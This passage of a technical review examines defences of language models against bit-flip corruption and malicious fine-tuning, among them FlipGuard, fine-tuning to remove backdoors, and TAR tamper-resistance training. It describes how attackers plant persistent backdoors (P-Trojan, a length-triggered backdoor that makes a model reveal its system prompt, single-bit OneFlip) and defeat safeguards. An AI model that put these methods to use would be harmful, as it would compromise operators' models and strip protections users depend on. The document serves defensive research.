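| Llama 3.2-1B, GSM8K | 44.41% | 32.35% | 38.84% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B, MMLU | 47.61% | 33.19% | 39.34% |
| GPT-2, perplexity | 40.45 | 92.64 | 56.29 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B, perplexity | 22.89 | 55.94 | 40.62 |

On these tests FlipGuard undoes 29% to 70% of the damage. The defended GPT-2 still misclassifies 19% of the SST-2 sentences, compared with 7% before the flips. OpenLLaMA-3B's perplexity remains nearly twice its clean value, which most operators would not accept for a model that writes text. The comparison doesn't include clean accuracy for the defended models, so we don't know how much the defence reduces accuracy when no bits flip.

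FlipGuard had the best score in 15 of 18 comparisons with five other defences. NeuroPots, which adds decoy neurons to attract an attacker's flips, did slightly better in the other three. The binarisation and clustering methods of 2020 left GPT-2 at 71.32% on SST-2, worse than with no defence. This is unsurprising, since forcing a trained language model's weights towards two values does a lot of damage by itself.

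Chen and colleagues also tested each half of the method separately, on GPT-2 and SST-2:

| Share of numbers with a flip | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Exponent protection alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 81.31% | 82.44% | 84.32% | 85.92% |
| 1% | 75.61% | 77.32% | 78.34% | 80.58% |
| 5% | 66.31% | 72.12% | 74.23% | 76.56% |
| 10% | 60.81% | 70.97% | 71.56% | 74.12% |

Protecting the exponent helps more than fine-tuning at every rate, though by less than a point at 10%. At 1%, fine-tuning adds only 1.7 points on its own, about the size of the variation the paper reports around each score, and 2.2 points to a model that already has exponent protection. Fine-tuning looks much more useful at 10%, but a tenth of all weights is far more damage than any functioning memory should produce. Even one flip in 1% of 32-bit weights is well above the worst rate GPUThor achieved.

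The experiments used only random flips and did not search for the most damaging bits, so we don't know how many flips an attacker would need. Clearing the top exponent bit would remove the attacker's best target in a floating-point model, and is probably the more valuable half of FlipGuard against a deliberate attack. The attacker could still flip sign bits and the remaining exponent bits.

### Do the scores fit the paper's own account?

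Chen and colleagues say that flips in the top exponent bit do the most harm, and their explanation is sound. But if that is right, an undefended GPT-2 should not score 75.61%.

One per cent of GPT-2's weights is about 1.24 million. If one of the 32 bits in each of these weights flips at random, about 39,000 of the flips will hit the top exponent bit. Nearly all of those bits were 0 before the flip, so a weight of 0.05, for example, would become 1.7 × 10³⁷. With thousands of such weights spread through every layer, the model's outputs would be meaningless or undefined, and its accuracy on a test with two possible answers per question would fall to about 50%.

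The problem is clearer in a smaller experiment in the same paper, where flipping 1,000 random bits in GPT-2's feed-forward layers lowered accuracy on SST-2 only from 92.73% to 92.23%. About 31 of those flips should have hit a top exponent bit, and the chance that none did is about one in 60 trillion. Every sentence passes through the feed-forward layers, so damage there is less likely to go unnoticed than damage to the embedding of a rare word.

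The ablation supports the same conclusion. Clearing the top exponent bit exactly reverses a flip there, so the gain from exponent protection should show how much harm those flips did. Protection recovers only 2.73 of the 17.12 points lost at a 1% rate, so most of the damage would have come from other bits. The version fine-tuned without exponent protection also trained normally and improved the score. That should have been impossible, because weights of 10³⁷ in the damaged copy would give an enormous or undefined loss, and one update with such a loss could ruin the clean weights.

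Other researchers' experiments with floating-point weights support the paper's explanation but not its scores. In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) flipped only the top exponent bit in Llama-3.2-1B, stored in bfloat16. With an average of 1.5 flips per trial, the model did little better than guessing in 10 of 100 trials, and with 0.15 flips per trial, in one. At that rate of about one collapse for every 15 flips, a model with 39,000 flips would almost certainly collapse. The comparison is rough because most of their flips hit activations, which outnumber the weights by about 156 to 1 in that test. However, flips in weights are unlikely to be milder, since a damaged activation disturbs one calculation while a damaged weight takes part in all of them. Galil and colleagues also found that one random exponent flip in the first five blocks of Qwen3-30B-A3B reduced its accuracy to 6%.

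FlipGuard's results fall gradually, from 81% to 61% as the flip rate rises a hundredfold, which is more typical of weights that have no exponent. In *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories with Permutation Invariance Enabled Selective (PIES)* (2026), a BERT model with binary weights and 4-bit activations lost little accuracy until more than 5% of its weight bits had flipped. But even integer weights do not always degrade so gradually. In *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) stored the 124-million-weight GPT-2 in INT8 and flipped 1% of the bits in part of the model. Its perplexity rose from 43 to a million, the limit of their measurement. With error correction hidden in the weights and no retraining, perplexity was 44. Their rate is per bit, so it amounts to about eight flips per hundred INT8 weights.

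It is unclear what FlipGuard's 1% refers to. The pseudocode flips one bit in 1% of the weights, but the comparison with ordinary error correction suggests a higher rate. A standard code corrects any single flip in a 64-bit block, which holds two 32-bit weights. At the pseudocode's rate, the code would fail only where both weights in a block had a flip, so it would remove 99% of the flips. In the published results, however, it raised GPT-2's accuracy by less than a point, to 76.52%. If 1% of all *bits* had flipped, about one block in six would contain more than one flip and the code would leave half of the flips uncorrected, which fits the small gain better. But then more than a million top exponent bits would have flipped, and the undefended score would be even harder to explain.

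The most likely explanation is that the test program left out the top exponent bit, limited the damaged values, or replaced undefined results with ordinary numbers. Any of these would make the flips much milder than the description implies. Chen and colleagues name a public code repository, and its fault-injection routine is the best starting point for anyone who wants to build on the method. Until someone settles the question, the results are modest evidence that fine-tuning can help against moderate random changes to weights, but they don't reliably show what happens to an unprotected floating-point model in faulty memory.

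Physical faults may also differ considerably from one random flip per weight. In *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), electromagnetic pulses aimed at hardware running small models set whole bytes at once. After one pulse, about 1.3% of the 32-bit weights in the affected block were no longer valid numbers, and others exceeded 10³⁰. Clearing the top exponent bit would turn such an invalid number into one between 1 and 2 in size, which is still wrong, but the model might keep working.

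### What the 22% overhead means

FlipGuard's second pass would normally double the computation needed for fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues report that fine-tuning GPT-2 on SST-2 using FlipGuard with LoRA took only 22% more time than standard fine-tuning. They explain that LoRA lets the program compute both outputs in a single forward pass, sharing most of the matrix multiplications.

The figure makes most sense if "standard" means fine-tuning all the weights, which takes six operations per weight per token. With LoRA, the clean and damaged computations take four each, for a total of eight, which is 33% more than six but 100% more than ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. The two computations can share some work, but only until the first damaged layer, after which their inputs differ.

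If the 22% increase also held for a model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuning on a billion tokens would take about 35 GPU-hours instead of 29, or roughly $20 more at $3 an hour. But the 22% comes from a small model and short sentences, where a GPU spends much of its time on work other than large multiplications. A developer planning a bigger run should allow for the full doubling. Exponent protection doesn't require this training, and it gave the larger gain at a 1% rate.

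### Flips that happen during fine-tuning

The flips that FlipGuard creates on purpose exist only in the damaged copy, which the program discards. A flip caused by faulty hardware can pass into the clean weights and stay there. Chen and colleagues compared the two situations on GPT-2 and SST-2:

| Where the flips occurred | 0.1% flips | 1% flips |
|---|---|---|
| All values, at inference | 81.31% | 75.61% |
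| Gradients only, during fine-tuning | 77.34% | 71.88% |
| All values, during fine-tuning | 75.12% | 69.89% |

Flips during fine-tuning lower scores by about six points more than flips at inference, and flips in the gradients alone account for nearly two-thirds of that difference. A corrupted gradient moves a weight in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount, and every later step builds on the wrong weight. Reloading the finished model doesn't help, because the saved file contains the error. These scores come from the same kind of simulation as the others, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

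Most fine-tuning runs on real faulty machines came out fine, but the timing of errors can matter as much as their size. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, one of fifteen such machines produced a Mistral-7B model that scored zero on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test, compared with 90.79% for the model from a healthy machine. Its loss had spiked near the end of training, whereas on other machines a spike came earlier and the remaining steps repaired the damage.

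*TrainSDC* reports a related pattern in pretraining. Its researchers corrupted 100,000 intermediate values in 1% of the training steps of two small language models, flipping four random bits in each value. Errors in most parts of the forward computation caused large but temporary jumps in the loss. The most lasting harm came from errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier words the model attends to. These errors barely changed the loss at first, so a developer who watches only for spikes would miss them.

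Gradients were fragile almost everywhere, for the same reason that small weights are. A gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has the exponent bits 01101011 in bfloat16, and flipping the 0 that counts for 16 makes it 65,536 times larger. *TrainSDC* therefore multiplies the loss by a power of two, which enlarges all the gradients. Multiplying by 2¹⁶ changes this gradient's exponent bits to 01111011. A flip in the same position then makes it 65,536 times smaller, which does far less harm than adding a huge false gradient. Scaling the loss, recomputing the queries and keys, and checking for abnormal values together added between 1.65% and 6.76% to the training time of models with up to about a billion weights.

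Hardware detects some memory errors. Ko and colleagues cite Meta's 54-day pretraining run for its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, during which uncorrectable memory errors interrupted the job 72 times. The team lost time but could resume from a checkpoint because the hardware had detected the errors. Silent errors are the greater worry for hardening. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) finds that permanent GPU faults can leave a model with meaningfully different weights while its training loss looks normal. A developer who runs FlipGuard on suspect hardware could therefore finish with a worse model than the original, so the result is worth testing against the original on a machine known to be sound.

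## Fine-tuning a model whose weights an attacker has targeted or changed

Many operators fine-tune a model to adapt it to their own work. Unlike FlipGuard, this ordinary training doesn't simulate damage to the weights, but it could still protect against attacks. Fine-tuning before an attack changes the weights slightly, so the bits an attacker has chosen might no longer be the right ones to flip, but this approach has a poor record. Fine-tuning after an attack might overwrite a behaviour that the attacker has planted. This worked almost perfectly in one study and failed in another, and the number of training rounds doesn't explain the difference.

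### Moving the bits an attacker has picked out

An attacker can download a public model, search it for critical bits, and flip the same bits on a machine where somebody else runs the model. If the operator has fine-tuned the model privately, its weights differ from those in the attacker's copy.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BitHydra*, tested whether this difference helps. Their attack makes a model write without stopping, which wastes the operator's computing time. A language model finishes an answer by choosing a special end token, whose score is

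*s* = *w* · *h*

where *h* is the list of numbers the model has computed from the text so far, and *w* is the row of output-layer weights that belongs to the end token. A few bit flips in that row, as few as three in Llama-3-8B, lower the score so far that the model hardly ever stops. The scores of all other tokens stay the same, so the text remains readable.

To test fine-tuning as a defence, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned three models with LoRA for three epochs on Alpaca, a dataset of about 52,000 instructions with sample answers. The table shows the share of answers that reached the 2,048-token limit, using figures from the paper's 2026 version. The last column comes from a separate test without fine-tuning, in which they raised the sampling temperature (how randomly the model picks among likely tokens) to 1.0.

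| Model | No defence | Fine-tuned | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 81% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% |

Fine-tuning helped Llama-3-8B most, but not enough to matter to an operator. The model's answers normally average 260 tokens. If 81% run to 2,048 tokens and the rest are normal length, the average is about 1,700, more than six times the usual number. Changing the temperature, which requires no training, weakened the attack more than fine-tuning did in all three models, although it makes a model's answers less predictable.

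The test favoured the defence because its 100 prompts were the first 100 in Alpaca, and the models had already trained on properly finished answers to them. The paper's first version, from 2025, reported 98% for all three models after the same kind of fine-tuning. That version's undefended scores match those of 16-bit models, whereas the 2026 version focuses on INT8, which may explain part of the difference.

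If an Alpaca example averages 150 tokens, three epochs of LoRA training on a model with 8 billion weights take about half an hour on one GPU, or $1.50 at the price assumed earlier, so cost is not the obstacle here.

### Why the old bits still work

LoRA often leaves *w* unchanged, because developers usually attach the added matrices to the attention and feed-forward layers and not to the output layer. Only *h* can then change, and probably not by much at the end of an answer, because the fine-tuned model still has to stop there. With *w* fixed, it can stop only if *h* still lines up with *w*.

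Training all the weights would also change *w*, but usually too little. Suppose the INT8 scale is 0.001 and one of the chosen weights is 0.020, which has the code 20. An update of 0.0002 is less than half a step, so the code stays at 20 after rounding. A larger update might move it to 21. Flipping the top bit changes 20 to −108 and 21 to −107. Either way, the flip lowers the weight by 0.128, which is 640 times the smaller update.

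Training can reverse the effect of a flip if the weight is very close to zero. When training moves a code from 1 to −1, the same flip raises the weight by 0.128 instead of lowering it. But if the weights in a row are spread over dozens of codes, only a small share of them lie that close to zero.

Floating-point weights are no safer. All numbers from 0.03125 up to 0.0625 have the same exponent bits, so a weight that training moves from 0.050 to 0.051 keeps its exponent. Flipping any one of its exponent bits still multiplies the weight by the same factor as before.

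Yan and colleagues describe the defence as disturbing the positions of critical bits selected on the original model, which implies that the attacker in this test reused the old list and didn't search again after the fine-tuning. If so, the attacker achieved the 81% to 94% in the table with outdated information, and private fine-tuning doesn't protect a model even when its new weights stay secret. An attacker who obtained those weights could run a new search and should do at least as well. The slower of the paper's search methods takes about two hours per flip on a single gaming graphics card, or six hours for three flips, so an attacker could finish a new search between weekly rounds of fine-tuning.

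Some bit flips plant a backdoor instead of causing obvious damage. A model with a backdoor works normally until its input contains a trigger, and then gives the output the attacker chose. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents OneFlip, an attack that plants a backdoor in a full-precision neural network by flipping a single bit. Earlier attacks of this kind needed tens or hundreds of flips. In the paper's example, a classifier reads every speed-limit sign that carries the trigger as a stop sign.

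Li and colleagues describe OneFlip as resilient to backdoor defences. This is plausible for any defence that inspects or cleans a model before release, because the bit is flipped later, in the memory of the running machine. Fine-tuning before the flip can't remove a backdoor that doesn't exist yet. It could only make the chosen bit useless to the attacker, and if that bit is in the exponent, the weight would have to change a lot.

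### Three attempts to remove a backdoor

Most tests of whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor start with a language model that an attacker has trained or edited before publishing it. The operator downloads the model and fine-tunes it on clean data, often without suspecting an attack.

Wang, Yang and colleagues report the best result for the defence in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (2026). Their backdoor works only if the prompt contains a trigger word and the operator runs the model with speed-optimised code, which rounds numbers slightly differently from ordinary code. They edited 200 rows of one weight matrix near the top of the model to magnify these rounding differences, then trained the layers above to turn them into a wrong answer. Anyone who tests the model with ordinary code will usually see nothing wrong.

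This backdoor worked on 85% of triggered inputs across seven models with 1 to 8 billion weights and four tasks with two possible answers. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned only the later layers on a small trusted dataset. The backdoor's success rate fell to an average of 0.6%, with no model above 2%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs averaged 100%. Fine-tuning was less effective in one model, Llama-3.2-1B, with another kind of optimised execution, where the backdoor's success rate fell from 58.7% to 12.8%.

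*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that proved harder to remove. The length of the input triggers it, so the attacker needs no unusual words. Once a prompt passes 64 tokens, the model starts to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from the company that runs it. Wen and colleagues planted the backdoor by mixing poisoned examples into CodeAlpaca, a programming dataset. They then fine-tuned the model once on AG News, where the task is to sort news articles by topic. Under the paper's default settings, that means three epochs of training on all the weights.

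After the fine-tuning, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time, compared with 100% before it for inputs safely past the threshold. The model, apparently Gemma-3-4B based on the comparison score, classified 91.55% of the articles correctly. A model that had never had the backdoor scored 91.68%, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor to the operator.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) considered an attacker who expected the operator to fine-tune the model and prepared for it. It compared several ways of planting a backdoor in three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, then put each model through two rounds of clean fine-tuning. The first round used SST-2, a set of film reviews that the attacker had also used to plant the backdoor. The second used school mathematics problems and short programming tasks,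 with some clean reviews mixed in so that the model would not forget how to classify them.

The table shows how often the backdoor worked at release, after the first round and after the second.

| How the attacker planted it | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger of rare words | 46% → 0% → 0% | 87% → 4% → 2% |
| Trigger optimised to work at release | 100% → 4% → 17% | 100% → 77% → 29% |
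| Direct editing of the weights | 53% → 54% → 52% | 49% → 53% → 55% |
| Trigger optimised to survive (P-Trojan) | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the simplest backdoor and had no effect on P-Trojan. In the smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, P-Trojan still worked 99% of the time after both rounds.

The results for direct editing would be the most relevant to corrupted weights, but they are hard to interpret. For the other methods, success means that the model refuses to answer, but for direct editing Cui and colleagues kept the editing method's original set-up. If the target in that set-up is the answer "negative", about half of all film reviews would count as successes even without a backdoor, so success rates near 50% would be little evidence of one.

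### What decides whether the backdoor survives

Clean fine-tuning never aims at the backdoor, because the operator doesn't know the trigger. It can weaken the backdoor only as a side effect. Let *g*_c be the gradient of the loss on clean examples and *g*_b the gradient of the loss on the attacker's examples. A small training step of size η against *g*_c changes the attacker's loss by about

−η ‖*g*_b‖ ‖*g*_c‖ cos φ

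where φ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point in opposite directions, cos φ is negative, and each clean step makes the backdoor less reliable. If they point in similar directions, clean training strengthens it. P-Trojan searches for trigger words that make cos φ as large as possible and then trains the backdoor in with those words. To keep the search manageable, it compares gradients with respect to the numbers in the model's last layer, not with respect to billions of weights.

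Cui and colleagues measured a cos φ of 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for a rare-word trigger. After clean fine-tuning on film reviews, P-Trojan still worked every time, while the rare-word trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 70%. This only partly fits the theory, because 0.20 is also positive, so under the formula the rare-word backdoor should have survived too.

The study's more careful bound helps to explain the loss. It adds a penalty for the total distance Δ that the weights move:

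loss after ≤ loss before + (β/2) Δ² − *v* *G* Δ cos φ

Here β, *v* and *G* are positive constants that depend on the model and the data. The last term keeps the attacker's loss down, but the penalty grows with the square of Δ and exceeds it once Δ passes 2*vG* cos φ / β. With the same constants, the weights can move three times as far before the guarantee fails when cos φ is 0.60 as when it is 0.20.

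A test on Qwen2.5-1.5B supports the idea that P-Trojan depends on the clean task. When the second round left out the film reviews, P-Trojan's success fell to 67%, but accuracy on the reviews also fell, from 94.3% to 80.8%. Accuracy was 87.8% when the reviews were included and 95% when part of the model was frozen, and the backdoor worked every time in both cases. An operator who tries to preserve the model's old skills therefore also preserves the backdoor.

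The backdoor that Wang and colleagues removed was much more fragile. It relied on tiny rounding differences, and moving the model from one optimised program to another reduced the backdoor's average success rate from 85.1% to 55.3%. The clean fine-tuning also retrained the layers that turned those differences into wrong answers, and the attacker had done nothing to make the backdoor survive fine-tuning.

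In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the operator trained the model to sort news articles. This doesn't teach a model to keep its instructions secret, so most of the backdoor's weakening was probably accidental. Fine-tuning on long prompts that ask for the system prompt, with refusals as the correct answers, might have worked better, but an operator would have to suspect this particular backdoor to choose such data.

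Even examples that directly contradict a backdoor may not stop it. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues added 100 correctly labelled examples that met the trigger condition to the training data used to plant the backdoor, which by default contained 300 poisoned examples. A backdoor tied to one exact input length then worked 78% of the time, but one that responded to any length above a threshold still worked 95% of the time. The correctly labelled examples were mixed with poisoned ones in the same training run, so they might work better in a later run on clean data.

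The number of rounds explains little. One round almost eliminated the backdoor in seven models, while two rounds did nothing to P-Trojan. Model size doesn't explain the results either, since P-Trojan survived in models no larger than the smallest ones that Wang and colleagues cleaned. A defender can choose training data that work against likely backdoors and retrain the layers most likely to carry them, but can't control whether the attacker prepared for fine-tuning.

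### Fine-tuning again and again

If an operator repeats the fine-tuning on a schedule, the second round can partly undo the effect of the first. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the trigger optimised to work at release succeeded 4% of the time after the first round and 17% after the second, so an operator who tested only after the first round would have underestimated the risk.

P-Trojan survived every fine-tuning sequence Cui and colleagues tried in which the training data included some film reviews. It still worked 98% of the time when they reversed the order of the two rounds, and every time after fine-tuning on a related task that grades film reviews on a five-point scale. Results from two rounds don't show what would happen after twenty. The models were also small, so the figures may not hold for a model with 70 billion weights.

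Each round of fine-tuning needs little computation, but the model may lose old skills and safety training, which is a bigger drawback. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that even harmless training examples can weaken the safety training of models that follow instructions. The operator would therefore have to test the model's refusals as well as its accuracy after every round, and that could easily take longer than the training.

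The survey also finds that defences designed for one stage, such as before or after fine-tuning, rarely work against attacks made at another. Direct weight-editing attacks that worked on earlier models have less effect on modern ones.

### Training a flipped bit away

The backdoors in all three removal studies came from training or editing a model, so the studies don't show how fine-tuning affects weights corrupted by a memory fault when the operator has no clean copy to reload. A rough calculation suggests fine-tuning would work much better against some bit flips than others.

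Fine-tuning moves a flipped weight back to its old value very slowly. With Adam, a weight typically moves by no more than about the learning rate in each step. At the learning rate of 0.00005 that Wen and colleagues use, undoing the change of 0.128 from the INT8 example would take about 2,560 steps, all in the same direction.

However, other weights can make up for the error much sooner. Suppose a flip in one of the 4,096 weights in Llama-3-8B's end-token row has lowered the end token's score, and the entries of *h* are all about the same size. If one training step moves each of the other 4,095 weights by 0.00005 in the helpful direction, their combined effect is 4,095 × 0.00005, or about 0.20, which is more than the 0.128 that the flip took away. In practice it would take longer, because an attacker chooses weights where *h* is large, and the correction has to suit every text. Still, a model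 that never stops writing makes an obvious error on every training example, so its gradients point towards a correction.

When a flip plants a backdoor, the model still answers correctly on clean data, so the loss is low and the gradients contain little information about the flipped weight. Fine-tuning might leave such a flip in place for the same reason that it left P-Trojan in place.

In a floating-point model, a flipped exponent bit could also prevent fine-tuning, because a weight of 10³⁸ is likely to make the loss undefined. The operator would have to find that weight and replace it with a reasonable value, such as zero, before fine-tuning could begin to recover the lost accuracy.

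## Adversarial training against malicious fine-tuning: tamper-resistant safeguards

Malicious fine-tuning can make an open-weight model stop refusing dangerous requests, or restore knowledge its developer tried to remove. Unlike a bit-flip attack, it happens on the attacker's own computer, so the developer can't check the weights or reload a clean copy. Any protection has to be built into the weights before release.

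In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to protect a model against malicious fine-tuning with a form of adversarial training on weights called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is far larger than any model that Stutz and colleagues trained against bit flips. TAR performed well in its first tests but much worse when other researchers repeated them.

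### How the training works

Most of the experiments aimed to remove expert knowledge of one subject (biosecurity, chemical security or cybersecurity) and keep everything else. The program first pushes the model's internal values towards random numbers whenever it reads text on the restricted subject. Fine-tuning could easily reverse this, so the program then runs 750 rounds of the following steps:

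1. It copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At intervals along the way, for example every fourth step, it tests the copy on text that the simulated attack did not use, and computes a gradient that would make the attack less successful.
3. It computes another gradient, at the original weights, that preserves ordinary ability on harmless text.
4. It discards the copy and uses all these gradients to update the original weights.

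The 64 simulated steps are called the inner loop, and the 750 updates to the real model are the outer loop. The quantity that training minimises is

λ_TR · (average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ))) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where θ stands for the real weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is low if the attacked model still lacks the restricted knowledge. L_retain is low if the real model predicts harmless text well and its internal values stay close to those it had when the rounds began. The two λ values set the balance, and for biosecurity they were 4 and 1. Unlike the min-max objective for bit flips, this one averages over a chosen set of attacks and doesn't look for the worst.

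For L_TR, the group got better results by maximising the entropy of the model's next-token predictions than by maximising the attacker's own loss. When they maximised the attacker's loss, the model learned to make it jump at the start of the attack, but it soon fell again. Entropy is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each possible next token. It is highest when all 128,256 tokens are equally likely, and the attacker's loss is then ln(128,256), or about 11.76. Training for high entropy eventually kept the attacker's loss high throughout the 64 steps.

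The gradient for the simulated attack is hard to compute exactly. The attacked weights are θ′ = θ + Δ, where Δ is the total change the attack has made, and Δ itself depends on θ. The exact gradient with respect to θ is

(I + ∂Δ/∂θ)ᵀ ∇L_TR(θ′)

where I is the identity matrix and ∂Δ/∂θ describes how the attack would have changed if it had started from slightly different weights. To calculate that part, the program would have to work back through the whole attack, storing or recomputing 64 versions of the model at 16 GB each. It therefore leaves ∂Δ/∂θ out and treats the attack as a fixed shift. It takes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it unchanged to the original ones, as Stutz and colleagues did with bit flips. The drawback is that this gradient ignores how a change in the starting weights would redirect the attack.

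### What the training costs

Tamirisa and colleagues used eight 80 GB A100 GPUs. They don't give a running time, but their settings allow an estimate of the computation. Each round takes 81 passes: 64 for the simulated attack, 16 to test it at every fourth step, and one for the harmless text. Over 750 rounds that makes 60,750 passes, compared with 750 for ordinary fine-tuning with the same number of updates.

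The program treats each point along a single 64-step attack as the end of a shorter attack. Simulating attacks of every length from 1 to 64 steps separately would take much more computation, since it would require 1 + 2 + … + 64 = 2,080 attack steps per round.

If each pass covers 64 texts of 256 tokens, the run processes about a billion tokens. By the earlier rule of thumb, this would take 33 hours on one H100, or about half a day on eight A100s. Real runs with simulated damage have taken two or three times as long as such estimates, so a day to a day and a half on the A100s is a safer guess. With the same adjustment, the run would cost $200 to $300 on H100s at $3 an hour. Longer texts would raise these figures in proportion.

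In *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), tamper-resistance training with a similar method for image generators took about 36 hours for 20 epochs on one RTX 5090 graphics card. Each epoch took roughly four times as long as an epoch of the ordinary protective training before it. Epochs with five simulated attack steps per update took about a third longer than epochs with three, which implies that the rest of the work takes as long as about three simulated steps. At that rate, an epoch with 64 simulated steps per update would take about eight times as long as one with five.

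Longer simulated attacks seem to give more protection. Tamirisa and colleagues compared inner loops of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and the longer the loop, the longer a real attacker had to train before the loss began to fall. A developer can therefore make a model more robust by using more computation, but resisting an attack of many thousands of steps might require a far longer inner loop. The group lists the computing needed for larger models as one of the method's limitations.

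### The original results

The tests used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge that is related to dangerous topics but not itself dangerous. Random guessing gives a score of 25%. For each restricted subject, the group ran 24 or 26 fine-tuning attacks of 500 steps, nearly eight times as long as the simulated ones. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier knowledge-removal method that doesn't simulate attacks.

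| Accuracy | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted subject, original model | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Restricted subject, TAR before attack | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| Restricted subject, TAR after attacks | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Restricted subject, RMU after attacks | 64.9% | 46.0% | 42.2% |
| Other subjects, original model | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
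| Other subjects, TAR before attack | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

The simulated attacks account for most of the protection. A biosecurity model trained with only the first stage of the method scored 61.6% after attacks, compared with 35.2% for the full version. The full version also lost an average of 10.6 points in other subjects. Lowering λ_TR from 4 to 1 reduced that loss to 4.8 points and raised the score after attacks only to 39.9%, which looks like a better trade-off.

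TAR did less well at making a model keep refusing harmful requests, though this version was trained for only 100 rounds. After fine-tuning attacks, prompts designed to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the original model. Before any attack, they succeeded 31.4% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the original, so the hardened model was less safe as released. Its conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

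### What happened when others repeated the tests

Four months after the first release, Qi, Wei and colleagues tested the public biosecurity models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They repeated three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random order of the training data. The original results fell within the range they found, but the best run of each attack recovered more than 60% accuracy. An attacker can keep the best of several runs, so an average over runs makes the defence look stronger than it is.

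Small changes to the fine-tuning procedure made the attacks succeed more reliably. Fine-tuning on data that left out the restricted knowledge also restored much of it, so TAR had probably hidden the knowledge without removing it. Qi and colleagues suspect that the defence depended on instability at the start of fine-tuning, when very large gradients could change the weights enough to ruin the model. A steadier training run avoided this instability.

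They also objected to how the original paper summarised its attacks. Its first version reported an average over 28 attacks and claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps. Only two of the 28 were of the most effective kind, so that kind had little influence on the average, although a real attacker would choose it.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the discrepancy to a software bug. Their test attacks had used only data orders that also occurred during hardening, so the model had in effect trained on the test conditions. After they fixed the bug, the protection was consistent for 500 steps but varied widely at 1,000. In the revised paper, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps rather than thousands.

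The hardened model also lost much more of its ordinary ability than the first tests had suggested. Qi and colleagues found that its accuracy fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 54.7% to 21.1% on a programming test. On MMLU, the kind of test the original paper had relied on, it fell only from 65.7% to 55.0%. MMLU requires the model only to pick one of four options, whereas GSM8K requires a worked solution, and the hardened model often wrote nonsense, even in answer to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?".

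### Where matters stand in 2026

Later independent tests also gave poor results. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 models in nine ways and scored their harmfulness from 0 to 1, counting only attacks that preserved at least 90% of a model's ability. Every model scored at least 0.74 under its worst attack. The public TAR model's worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was about 18% instead of 45%. Eight percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

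They also tested TAR themselves on three models. It lowered the average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 in one model and had no effect in the other two. They then tuned the settings of a version of TAR, which lowered harmfulness after a much weaker attack from 0.39 to 0.22, but harmfulness after the full attack was still at least 0.82. In preliminary tests, undefended models with 32 and 70 billion weights were as easy to corrupt as smaller models from the same families.

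Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that TAR partially protected against a direct weight edit that it had not simulated, but accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.0% to 47.4%.

TAR has many successors. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen such defences, twelve of them published since 2025. Booster trains the model so that one simulated attack step makes little progress. AntiDote trains the model against LoRA matrices that another program generates to do damage. CTRAP and SEAM try to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's general ability, leaving the attacker with a useless model. Booster and CTRAP simulate one attack step where TAR simulates 64, so they need much less compute.

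The group tested six of the fifteen defences, though not TAR, on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They ran the same attack for longer than usual, with three step sizes. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, all six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B finished with harmfulness scores within 0.013 of the undefended version's. However, one defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low in Zephyr-7B throughout, and in several runs the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability.

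Zloczower and colleagues argue that these defences fail because the developer chooses a defence once, before release, and the attacker then decides how long to train. A defence built around an attack of limited length can delay a patient attacker but not stop one. Delay may still be useful if it makes the attack too expensive for most people. However, Hossain and colleagues cite a review that puts the best resistance confirmed by outside testers at about several hundred training steps, which cost little to run on a model with 8 billion weights.

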